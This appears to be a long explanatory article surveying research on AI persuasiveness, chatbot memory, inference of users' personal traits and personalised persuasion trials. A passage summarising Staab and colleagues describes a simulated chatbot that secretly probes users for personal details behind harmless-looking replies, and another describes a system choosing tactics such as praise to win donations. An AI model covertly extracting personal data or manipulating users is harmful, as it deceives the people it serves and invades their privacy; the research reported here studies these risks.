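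Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words matter because they carry more facts. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Slowing it lowered participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong its arguments were by nearly 12 points each. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well understood they felt fell about half as much. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

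Another live-chat study had similar results. According to UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), GPT-4 wrote four times as many sentences as the human persuaders. Much of its success came from practical details, such as the names of vegan brands. The humans were better at asking questions to learn about the other person.

But the number of facts can't be the whole explanation. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to a debater's conversation, a 54% rise, which implies that debaters went from roughly three claims to between four and five. The slowed-down AI made 12 claims and did no better. AI gained 4.2 points by going from 12 claims to 37, or about 2.6 points for each doubling. At that rate, the slowed-down AI should have beaten the debaters by more than three points. The debaters seem to have persuaded more with each fact, perhaps by choosing facts that suited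 the person or by asking better questions. It's also possible that relying on information is a poor strategy in 51 words, and that the slowed-down AI would have done better with different instructions.

### Arguing back

Slowing AI down also raised participants' ratings of how human-like it was by 7.5 points, and people may resist a human persuader more than a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to another participant and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's original view.

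People who thought their partner was an AI disagreed openly less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They were also more likely to be persuaded. Tomaino's explanation is that people don't bother to argue back because they assume an AI can't change its mind, so they don't think of reasons that would strengthen their existing belief. In pilot studies, many participants described an AI's position as hard-coded.

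Three further tests fit this explanation. When the researchers told participants that the AI was open to persuasion, or gave them the goal of persuading their partner, participants argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The advantage of the AI label disappeared when participants received a message they could not answer. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling a written message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive.

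Tomaino's finding suggests a second reason for the tie with the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants what they were talking to or ask them to guess, but a partner that produces 294 words in a second is easy to identify as an AI. If participants recognised the full-speed AI and argued with it less, slowing it down may have removed this advantage as well as some of its facts. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

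The label doesn't always matter in conversation, though. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a preregistered experiment with 955 people, presented the same kind of chatbot as either an AI or a human expert. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that the change in belief did not depend on which one people thought they were talking to. Perhaps people are as reluctant to argue with an expert as with a machine, whereas Tomaino's participants thought their human partner was someone like themselves. Facts can also refute a conspiracy theory more easily than a preference for morning exercise.

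### Why earlier studies found no difference

Six months before these experiments appeared, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found almost no difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Across seven studies with 17,422 participants, AI was more persuasive by an average of 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval: −0.05 to 0.09).

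The review covered research available by May 2025, and five of its 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old. In seven of the 12, participants read a single text instead of having a conversation. People writing such texts don't need to hurry, and most of the texts were under 200 words, so AI gained nothing from its speed. If AI's lead comes from throughput, these seven comparisons should have come out roughly even, as the comparison with the slowed-down AI did.

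Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also attributes AI's later lead to newer models and live conversation. The review by Hölbling and colleagues supports this only weakly. Neither the model nor the format made a reliable difference when analysed separately. When the researchers analysed model, format and subject together, conversation improved AI's result against humans by about half a standard deviation. But the same calculation ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, which is hard to believe, and 12 results are too few to estimate five effects at once. The researchers urge considerable caution about it.

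Results also varied widely between the studies behind the average. One of the seven, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet against people who earned money for persuading. Both tried to sway participants' quiz answers in live conversation. Claude was more successful, whether the persuaders argued truthfully or deceptively. Of the older studies, this one most resembled the 2026 experiments, although its human persuaders were not experts.

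### Raising money for charity

Changing a rating on a questionnaire costs participants nothing, so Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations in their fourth experiment. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation of about ten minutes. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Their pay was again £140 an hour.

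The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier research had found that conversations full of facts were better at changing people's opinions than at getting them to act, so the researchers told Claude to focus on facts about what a donation achieves in practice.

AI raised more money than the canvassers. Its lead was 14.7 pence per participant in the November version of the paper, up from 10.8 pence in the June version. In June, the researchers described AI as nearly three times as effective, because it raised donations by 17.2 pence compared with the control group, while the canvassers raised them by 6.4 pence. That ratio is very rough, since the canvassers' effect was only just distinguishable from zero.

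Participants also said that the AI did more than the canvassers to help them plan how they would give, although its instructions did not mention planning. They found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, which is a little surprising because people usually consider warmth a human fundraiser's strength.

### How far "superhuman" applies

In typed conversations with strangers, AI was more persuasive than the best people the researchers could recruit. It is less certain that AI would also win in other settings. Competitive debaters train to speak, and canvassers usually meet people in person, but both groups had to type. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, a person can say nearly 240 words in the 95 seconds a debater needed to type 54. An AI could not talk much faster and still be easy to follow, so a spoken contest might remove most of its advantage in how much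 it can say in a given time.

Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people might do better in speech, where rapport and a speaker's standing may matter more. But they cite research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and another study in which sympathetic listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. These findings are a reason not to assume a human voice would make a large difference, but they don't show how a champion debater would do against an AI in a spoken debate.

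The website also slowed people down. It blocked copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. The researchers acknowledge that people might respond faster where they can paste in prepared answers. A campaign volunteer with a file of good replies might therefore come closer to AI than the debaters did. The researchers add that AI's lead over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

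Another objection is that the participants earned about £12 an hour and had agreed to take part in a conversation. Simon thinks getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Hackenburg and colleagues largely agree, writing that 14 minutes of sustained engagement is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and that for mass persuasion the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. The AI's long replies may depend more on readers being paid than the debaters' short ones do, because people reading in their own time can stop after the first few lines.

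The shifts in opinion also shrank substantially over time, whether the persuader had been human or AI. In September 2026, the researchers invited all the participants to answer the same questions again, typically ten months after the first two experiments and about five months after the others. Participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus, and the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers suggest testing whether repeated conversations would sustain the effects, since people may talk to the same chatbot many times.

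Linch thinks the paper substantially overstates its result on donations, because a choice about a fraction of a pound may not generalise to real giving. By comparison, AppcoUK's record is £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each, and those donors were not giving away part of a bonus they had just received. Hackenburg and colleagues call the £1 donation consequential but low-stakes, and say AI's persuasiveness may differ for large or regular donations and for votes.

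## How chatbots build a picture of their users

The persuaders in these contests were strangers to the people they talked to. A chatbot that someone uses every day may have months of conversations to draw on, and it can infer things the person never stated. Researchers use the term "user model" for what a system represents about a particular user, whether in a stored profile or inside the language model while it answers. Researchers were building user models decades before language models could hold a conversation.

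### A librarian that worked by stereotype

Rich (1979), in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, described GRUNDY, a program that suggested novels as a librarian might. The *Preface* to a later journal issue on user modelling names it as one of two possible starting points for the field. A librarian can form an impression of a stranger from their age, their clothes and a question or two. GRUNDY could not see its users, so it asked new ones for their name and a few words describing themselves.

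Many of these words triggered a stereotype, a cluster of characteristics that tend to go together. Each characteristic had a value, usually between −5 and 5, and a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000. The stereotype of a sports person, for example, set the taste for thrills at 5 with a rating of 700, and the taste for romance at −5 with a rating of 500. Most users triggered several stereotypes. If two of them disagreed on a numerical scale, GRUNDY took an average weighted by the ratings, and it recorded which stereotypes had contributed. It used the resulting profile to choose a book and to decide which of the book's features to mention.

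In Rich's sample conversation, a user named John Greene included "jewish" among the words he used to describe himself. GRUNDY inferred that he was politically liberal and interested in religious questions, and suggested a book about a girl who almost becomes a nun. When he turned it down, the program asked him about its reasons one at a time, starting with those it had least confidence in. His answer to the fourth question showed that he had no interest in the relationship between man and God, and GRUNDY corrected his profile.

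Rich tested GRUNDY on 23 people. They said they might like 102 of its 141 suggestions (72%), compared with 54 of 114 books picked at random (47%). However, the features mentioned in the random books' descriptions were also picked at random, so part of GRUNDY's lead may have come from describing books more attractively rather than choosing better ones. A user model can help a system sell things to people as well as find what suits them.

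Two decades later, Zukerman and Litman (2001), in *Natural Language Processing and User Modeling*, reviewed what user models had achieved. Researchers had hoped they would help programs understand people, adapt to them and serve a wider public. Some systems could infer an unstated intention or adjust an explanation to the reader's expertise. But most were research prototypes for narrow subjects, and few could hold a full conversation in which each reply updated the model.

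Handwritten rules were one obstacle to user modelling. Two researchers had separately written general rules for inferring what a user knows, for example that someone who doesn't ask about a term understands it, and the two sets hardly overlapped. Evaluation was another obstacle, because researchers had to show that the user model was accurate and that it improved the system, and the field had no agreed way to do either.

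One system in the review already used its model of the listener to choose between true statements. In its example, a job applicant suspects that the interviewer is biased against people in relationships, so the applicant says "I live alone" instead of "I have a boyfriend".

### What ChatGPT remembers

A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless the software around it supplies the information again. Chatbot memory does this by extracting information from past conversations, storing it, and adding the relevant parts to later ones.

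*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes a prompt for extracting lasting facts about a user, such as habits, background and goals, from the user's messages alone. The language model must give a reason for each fact and a confidence score between 0 and 1, with at least 0.9 for something the user stated outright and below 0.3 for a very speculative guess. If someone asks several times for lunch recipes without meat, the model might list "is vegetarian" with a score of 0.7. The prompt was written for research, not for a commercial chatbot. Its output closely resembles GRUNDY's records, which also combined a characteristic, a rating and a justification.

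OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes two changes to how ChatGPT stores memories. The first version, from April 2024, kept a list of notes and usually needed a strong cue to add one, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that collects useful information from past chats without being asked. A new version, introduced in June 2026, also revises memories as time passes, so that the planned trip is later recorded as a past one.

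In the third step, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT may add relevant information from past conversations to new ones, much as it adds users' own standing instructions. The model then receives this information along with the new question. In one of the company's examples, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash control with "my underwater photography setup". ChatGPT produces a general checklist without memory, but with memory it recommends a particular part that fits the user's camera, housing and flash.

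Memory also causes mistakes. OpenAI gives the example of a user who is back home in California and wants a takeaway, but gets a list of restaurants in Singapore. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, the company's test scores for factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between the 2025 and 2026 systems, while adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3% and long-term accuracy from 52.2% to 75.1%. These scores measure how well ChatGPT uses what people have told it, but not how often it stores a false conclusion about someone.

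Users can inspect part of the picture a chatbot builds of them. The help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a summary of remembered information, which users can correct, and a list of sources that may appear below a personalised reply. The summary can omit details, and the list may not include everything that influenced the reply.

Deleting information from a chatbot can take several steps. Suppose a user once discussed her divorce with ChatGPT and now wants it to forget the subject. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring it up less, but deletes nothing. The chat and any saved memory of the divorce are stored separately, so she has to delete both, along with any uploaded file that mentions it. She also has to disconnect her email if ChatGPT has access to messages about the divorce. OpenAI may still keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days.

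A temporary chat creates no memories, but it can use existing ones unless the user chooses an unpersonalised chat before starting. Even with memory switched off, OpenAI allows limited use of earlier context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

### Guessing from clues

People also reveal things they never mention. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's users have a small child, so the odds that a particular user has one are 1 to 9. This user never mentions a child but asks how to hide vegetables in a pasta sauce, which someone with a small child is 20 times as likely to ask as someone without one. Multiplying the odds by 20 gives 20 to 9, a probability of 20/29, or 69%. Later the user asks how to get crayon off wallpaper, which someone with a small child is five times as likely to ask. The odds become 100 to 9, and the probability rises to 92%.

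The second multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent, meaning that, among parents and non-parents alike, people who ask the first question are no more likely than others to ask the second. A nursery cook without children might ask both. If all the non-parents who ask about hidden vegetables work in nurseries, and are as likely as parents to ask about crayon, the second question adds nothing and the probability stays at 69%. Rich saw a case in which three stereotypes that fitted one of GRUNDY's users all wrongly predicted that he would be interested in the conflict between art and science.

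A false stereotype makes the estimate even worse. If people with a small child are only twice as likely as others to ask the vegetable question, the two clues together give odds of 10 to 9, or a 53% chance, that the user has one. A system that still multiplied the odds by 20 would report 92% and be wrong about nearly half of such users. A language model can make the same mistake without doing this calculation explicitly, because it can learn exaggerated associations from its training text.

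Language models are good at inferring personal details from clues in text. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine models the comments from 520 profiles on the discussion site Reddit and asked them to infer eight personal attributes, including age, income and location. In one example, a commenter complained of getting stuck at a junction waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 identified this as a traffic manoeuvre used particularly in Melbourne and correctly named the city.

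The best result was 85% accuracy on the first guess and 95% within three guesses. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human readers and took about a 240th of the time. But the researchers had no confirmed facts about the commenters, so they read the profiles themselves and labelled the attributes they could work out, sometimes with the help of a web search. They produced 1,184 labels out of a possible 4,160 (eight attributes for each of 520 people). The 85% therefore measures how often a model agreed with a careful human reader when that reader had found some evidence, not the share of everyone's attributes that a model could identify.

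Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that acted as a pleasant conversation partner while following hidden instructions to find out the user's personal details. In each round, it privately updated its guesses about the user, then wrote a harmless-looking reply that steered the user towards revealing more. A persuader could use the same method, since ordinary users don't see a chatbot's instructions.

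Later research used real chat histories and people's own answers about themselves. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Meta's language model Llama 3.3 removed messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then guessed each person's country, gender and age bracket from the rest.

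The researchers report weighted F1, a score that accounts for both the people a model misses in each group and the people it wrongly includes. A perfect score is 1. The percentages in the table follow from their results for each group.

| Attribute | Weighted F1 | Correct guesses | Correct if always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 81% | 43% |
| Gender | 0.76 | 76% | 66% |
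| Age bracket (four options) | 0.51 | 52% | 40% |

Country was the easiest attribute to infer, partly because Brazilians tended to write in Portuguese. Place names may also have helped. The paper's introduction describes removing them, but its methods section describes detecting names only to count disclosures. The results for gender and age are less impressive. The model was right about gender only ten percentage points more often than someone who guessed "man" every time.

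Its mistakes were also concentrated in certain groups. It identified 89% of the men correctly but only half of the women, and it did not correctly identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. It placed about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis in the wrong country, often the United States or the United Kingdom. Zaman and Garimella examined 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring assumptions: that technical subjects indicate a man, technical skill indicates a Westerner, fluent English indicates an American, and contemporary interests indicate a young person.

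These assumptions can combine, as the nursery cook's questions did. Suppose a woman in Lagos asks about Linux, databases and network security. A system might count these topics as three separate clues that she is a man, although all three follow from her working in computing. One precaution is to let the model abstain. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), a model infers 24 attributes from accumulated memory summaries and is prompted to answer "undetermined" if it has no basis for a guess.

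Zaman and Garimella could compare chats with search and viewing histories for 212 of the Indian participants. ChatGPT conversations gave the best results for age, education and voting preference, Google searches for gender and income, and YouTube searches for religion. Even the best results for income (0.62) and voting preference (0.52) were modest. A chatbot provider therefore seems to learn about as much from conversations as a search company does from searches, though it learns somewhat different things.

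Personality is harder to infer. Psychologists commonly describe it using five traits: agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability, extraversion and openness. In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) trained a small language model on 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people to sort users into three levels of each trait. Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that accuracy reached 61% at best. Accuracy was higher with longer chat histories and poor for conscientiousness.

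For extraversion, accuracy was 44% above the baseline in relative terms in conversations about relationships and personal reflection, so a baseline of 33% would rise to about 48%. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) also urge caution in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, after testing three models on 555 interviews about people's recent experiences.

A chatbot may infer a user's personality more accurately if it can ask questions. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), a GPT-4 chatbot instructed to get people to talk about themselves estimated their personality traits with an average correlation of 0.44 with their questionnaire scores. Such estimates account for about a fifth of the variation in those scores. They are too rough to describe an individual reliably, but they could be useful to someone sending messages to millions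 of people.

Users supply a lot of material for these guesses. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages, most often about work and education. Only 1.5% of those messages stated the user's age, and 0.3% their gender. On average, 52% of a user's disclosures came in the first half of their history, so the rate was fairly steady. This gives little support to the idea that people open up more as they get used to a chatbot.

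Researchers know less about what people expect a chatbot to infer. According to *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), earlier work had shown that such inferences were feasible, useful and a threat to privacy, but had not shown when users would find them acceptable. That probably depends partly on what the inference is used for. Someone who mentions being vegetarian presumably wants recipes without meat, but may not expect the chatbot to use a request for cheap recipes to help estimate their income.

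### User models inside the language model

A language model can have a user model even if its developer never designed one and its memory is empty. It produces each word by converting the conversation into long lists of numbers and calculating with them. If these numbers differ systematically between conversations with older and younger users, the language model represents something about age.

Researchers can look for a chatbot's picture of its user with a probe, a small program that learns to read one attribute, such as age, from the numbers that the language model computes during a conversation. They gather conversations labelled with the user's age and record the model's numbers for each one. They then train the probe to predict the age from these numbers, and test it on conversations that were not used in training.

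A successful probe shows that the language model's internal numbers contain information about the user's age, but the model might not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can shift those numbers towards the pattern for a different age while leaving the conversation unchanged. If the answer changes in a relevant way, for example if the chatbot recommends a different pension plan, the representation of age probably influences its answers.

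*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a prototype called TalkTuner that uses both techniques. A dashboard beside the chat window shows the chatbot's estimates of attributes such as the user's gender, each with a confidence between 0 and 100%, and updates them as the conversation goes on. A user who disagrees with an estimate can click an arrow to set the correct value, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer.

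With such a dashboard, the woman in Lagos might discover that the chatbot had taken her for a man, correct the mistake and see whether its advice changed. ChatGPT's memory summary would not necessarily help her, because it lists remembered information, and a chatbot can form an internal estimate from the current conversation alone. Deleting every memory would therefore not prevent the mistake from recurring.

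A dashboard can also be wrong. Its percentages depend on the conversations used to train the probes, and if nearly all the programmers in those conversations were men, a probe could label a female programmer male with high confidence. Only someone with access to the language model's internal numbers can build such a dashboard, which for a commercial model generally means the company that runs it.

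### Choosing a strategy to suit the personality

Some researchers have built user models specifically for persuasion. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) describes a system that asks people to give to Save the Children, the charity in the canvassing experiment. The researchers started with psychological questionnaires and 1,017 typed conversations in which one person asked another to donate.

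After each exchange, the system estimates the other person's personality as a list of 81 numbers, made up of 25 numerical measures and eight numbers for each of seven categories. It uses this list and a summary of the conversation to score 27 strategies, such as appealing to logic, stressing the charity's credibility or praising the listener. It picks the strategy with the highest score, then searches the original conversations for a suitable sentence. If none fits well enough, a language model writes one. Because the personality estimate can change, the system might begin with figures about the charity and later switch to praise.

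The system learned these scores by trial and error. The reward for each step was meant to be 0.4*a* + 0.4*d* − 0.2*c*, where *a* is agreement to donate, *d* is the amount donated and *c* is changes of mind. The last term discourages the system from winning promises that people later break.

In tests, versions that used the personality estimate generally earned higher rewards than those that did not. However, a language model played the potential donors and other programs predicted the rewards, so no people took part. When Zeng and colleagues checked those programs against the original conversations, the predictions explained about 16% of the variation in donations and only 1% of the variation in agreement. The simulated donors were also not always convincing. In the paper's sample conversation, the system asks how much the donor would like to give, and the donor replies as if it were the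 fundraiser: "Would $2.0 feel comfortable for you today?"

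## Whether knowing the user makes a chatbot more persuasive

Because simulated donors can't show whether a user model helps to persuade real people, researchers need trials that randomly assign whether a chatbot receives information about the person it is talking to. Such trials are recent, and a review by Hölbling and colleagues of research up to May 2025 found only one study that had explicitly used personalisation. In the 19-model experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, information about the participant added just 0.4 points to the attitude shift. Results from smaller trials have ranged from a large gain to a loss.

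### Debates with GPT-4

The best-known evidence that personalisation makes a chatbot more persuasive comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people in the United States debate questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against either GPT-4 or another participant. The debates allowed four minutes for opening arguments, three for rebuttals and three for conclusions. Some opponents, both human and AI, also received information on the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

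Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. In the main comparison, the odds of closer agreement with the opponent were 81.2% higher among people who debated GPT-4 when it had access to their details than among people who debated a human who did not (95% confidence interval: 26.0% to 160.7%).

The 81.2% is an increase in the odds of agreement, not in the number of people who changed their minds. Suppose that 20% of the people who debated a human ended up agreeing with their opponent, which is odds of 1 to 4. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 1.812 to 4, or 31% of people, a gain of 11 percentage points. The gain would be 14 points if the starting figure were 50%, and about 4 if it were 5%.

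Salvi and colleagues also express the result by comparing pairs of debates. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with personal details was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Gizmodo reported this as the AI being "64.4% more persuasive", which is a different claim.

A simpler analysis, which the researchers consider less suitable for a five-point scale, gave an advantage of 0.36 points, equivalent to 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Part of this advantage was movement towards GPT-4's position. The rest arose because people in the other groups tended to become more convinced of the side they had argued for, which did not happen in this group.

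None of these figures isolates the effect of personal details, because they compare an AI that had them with humans who did not. Isolating it requires comparing GPT-4 with the details to GPT-4 without them. The original article reported a significant difference between the two, with a P value of 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a notice of September 2026, attributes that value to a calculation error and gives the correct one as 0.07, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The details raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%.

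The correction from 0.04 to 0.07 changes the strength of the evidence only slightly, and the width of that interval matters more. With 150 debates for each version of GPT-4, the trial's results are compatible with anything from no benefit from the details to a doubling of the odds. Humans who received the details did no better than humans without them, though they had only a few minutes to read and use them.

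The researchers found no meaningful difference in writing style between GPT-4 with the personal details and GPT-4 without them, so if the details did help, style doesn't explain how. They suspect that GPT-4 chose different issues to raise. In a debate on school uniforms, for example, it might mention the cost of clothes to someone who is out of work.

### Different kinds of tailoring

Personalisation covers several techniques, which may work for different reasons. If the homeowner considering a heat pump is 62, a system that knows only her demographic details might guess that she wants predictable bills in retirement. If she has said that she worries about noise, the system can address that belief directly. It can also match her style by writing short, blunt sentences like hers. A chatbot that has talked to her for months might also remember that her boiler broke down twice last winter.

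The guess about retirement could easily be wrong, whereas the noise and the boiler clearly bear on her decision. Matching her style might make her more willing to listen, but it gives her no new reason to buy anything.

A "non-personalised" chatbot usually starts without information about the user, as in the 19-model experiment, but it can still tailor its replies to what the person types. If the homeowner brings up the cost in her second message, a profile that mentioned it would have saved the chatbot one exchange.

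Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, point out that some earlier studies had no comparison group without personalisation. In the 2024 experiment on conspiracy theories, every persuasive conversation was personalised, so the experiment could not show how much personalisation contributed. In the election trials, a later analysis of personalised conversations identified personalisation as the most effective strategy, but when the researchers ran an experiment that included a group without personalised answers, they found no significant difference.

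### Circumstances and values

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) separated tailored arguments from a tailored style. They asked 240 American investors to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and the researchers chose them so that any order would be defensible. Participants then discussed their ranking with GPT-5.4 and could revise it afterwards. The researchers had assigned the model one of the six possible orders to defend, regardless of how the participant had ranked the companies.

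For half the participants, the model had to connect the argument in every reply to a concrete fact about their life, such as their occupation, income or household, and it also drew on a questionnaire about their values. Independently of this, half the participants talked to a version that matched its style to their personality, for example by using exclamation marks and emojis with a very extraverted person. The evidence about the companies stayed the same throughout.

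| Outcome | Arguments not tailored | Arguments tailored | Style not matched | Style matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% | 40.8% | 53.3% |
| Movement towards the AI's ranking (maximum 4) | 0.98 | 1.48 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| Shift in investment ratings towards the AI's ranking | 27.4 | 27.6 | 29.2 | 25.8 |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.20 | 4.79 | 4.86 |
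| Thought the AI's ranking was right (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.42 | 5.46 | 5.35 |

Tailored arguments clearly made people more likely to change their ranking. The effect of matching people's style was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

The rise from 35.0% to 59.2% includes changes in any direction, whereas the second row counts only movement towards the AI's order. Swapping two neighbouring companies counts as 2 on this second measure, so the extra half point equals one additional swap for every four people. Participants, who did not invest any money, also rated how likely they would be to invest in each company, and tailoring made no difference to how far those ratings moved towards the AI's view. Tailoring may have changed close decisions without making people much keener on the company the AI ranked highest.

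Even the untailored version had users' initial rankings, ratings and written reasons, and it began by responding to those reasons. The trial therefore tested how much more persuasive a chatbot becomes when it has information about users' circumstances as well as their opinions. Even with neither form of personalisation, 26.7% of people changed their ranking.

An investor's age and income affect how much risk to take, so a tailored argument could be a good reason. But the model could produce personal reasons for whichever ranking it had to defend, so two investors with the same age, income and priorities could each have been told that their circumstances favoured a different company. Participants were still persuaded even though they noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced by it. They did not rate the AI as more trustworthy or likeable.

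Yazan and colleagues, who also used GPT-5.4, found that tailoring made the model less persuasive. They told 407 people in the United Kingdom about a fictional city planning a flood barrier, and said that experts recommended setting aside a budget to cover risks. The assistant then gave everyone the same prepared counter-arguments. In the tailored version, it said it would explain them in terms of the participant's work, studies or hobbies, and added suitable analogies. The researchers also compared a neutral tone with a warm one that included praise and emojis.

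The plain, neutral assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding either tailoring or warmth alone made it about 7 points less persuasive on a scale from 0 to 100, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. The four versions did not detectably differ in their effect on decisions. Among people who had initially approved the experts' budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after the conversation, whichever version they talked to.

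The most likely reason these two trials conflict is that they differed in how relevant the tailoring was to the question. Income matters when someone is choosing an investment, but an analogy from gardening has no bearing on whether a flood budget is too large. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the analogies, which made answers about 21 words longer, diluted the argument. They also cite Teeny and Matz, two psychologists who argue that tailoring to a characteristic shouldn't help if the person doesn't consider it important. Announcing the tailoring may also have made people wary.

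The size of the trials could also explain some of the disagreement. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a simple comparison needs about 9,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point, and about 390 per group for a difference of five points. A trial with a few hundred participants would almost certainly miss a benefit as small as the 0.4 points in the 19-model experiment. When such a trial does find a clear effect, its estimate will often be too large, because small estimates are rarely statistically significant in a trial of that size.

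### Style and projected personality

The weak result for style matching in the investment trial may be partly due to how subtle the matching was. Participants who received the matched style rated the AI's style as only half a point more suited to them, on a seven-point scale, than other participants did. The equivalent difference for tailored arguments was more than two points.

A chatbot can also project the same personality to every user. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) created eight versions of a GPT-4o fundraising chatbot, each either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. Each of 360 participants talked to one version for three minutes about a fictional wildlife charity, then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give.

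Average donations did not differ significantly between the eight versions (P = 0.07). The pessimistic versions raised slightly more money, but the effect was borderline and explained only about 1% of the variation in donations. People found these versions less trustworthy and less competent, and felt worse after talking to them. Rahman and colleagues' interpretation is that people gave more to relieve a bad mood. But this does not fit the donation figures well, because participants who reported a better mood gave more.

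The trial is a weak test of authority, because people in a preliminary check correctly identified whether the chatbot was authoritative or submissive only 59% of the time. The trial does show that a fundraising chatbot's manner can affect what people think of it without clearly affecting their donations. Asking users whether they trust or like a chatbot is therefore a poor way to measure how much it persuades them.

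### Wrong profiles and live signals

The investors supplied their own details, so the AI's information about them was presumably mostly correct. A chatbot that infers such details from conversations will get some wrong. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) describes two studies in which some donation appeals were tailored to the wrong kind of person. Correctly tailored appeals raised more than generic ones in only one study, but wrongly tailored appeals consistently did worse than either kind. Readers may find a message that seems meant for someone else less relevant than a generic one.

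If a correct guess about the user gains *g* points of persuasion and a wrong one loses *l*, tailoring makes a system more persuasive on average only when the share of correct guesses exceeds *l*/(*g* + *l*). With a gain of one point and a loss of two, more than two-thirds of the guesses must be correct. Llama 3.3 guessed age correctly from ChatGPT histories 52% of the time, so tailoring based on those guesses would make such a system less persuasive. It would be better to tailor arguments only when a guess is likely enough to be correct, or to ask the user.

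A system could also respond to signals that the person doesn't choose to send. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people in virtual-reality headsets each hold four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions. In two of these, the model received measurements of the participant's heart rate and pupil size. The researchers told participants about this only halfway through.

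When the model had these signals, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards its position on a seven-point scale. People moved towards it in 53% of conversations with the signals and 26% of those without. The effect is large for such a small trial, which is a reason to wait for a replication. When Wei and colleagues withheld the signals, they also removed the instruction to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. In preliminary tests, that instruction alone sometimes led the model to adapt to emotions, so it may explain part of the effect. The model also asked fewer questions when it had the signals, so a more assertive manner might have persuaded people.

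### Memory over days and months

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, more closely matched how people use a chatbot with memory. On each of five consecutive days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes. One version of the chatbot had no access to earlier conversations, another received summaries of them, and a third had a profile of the user based on a long questionnaire.

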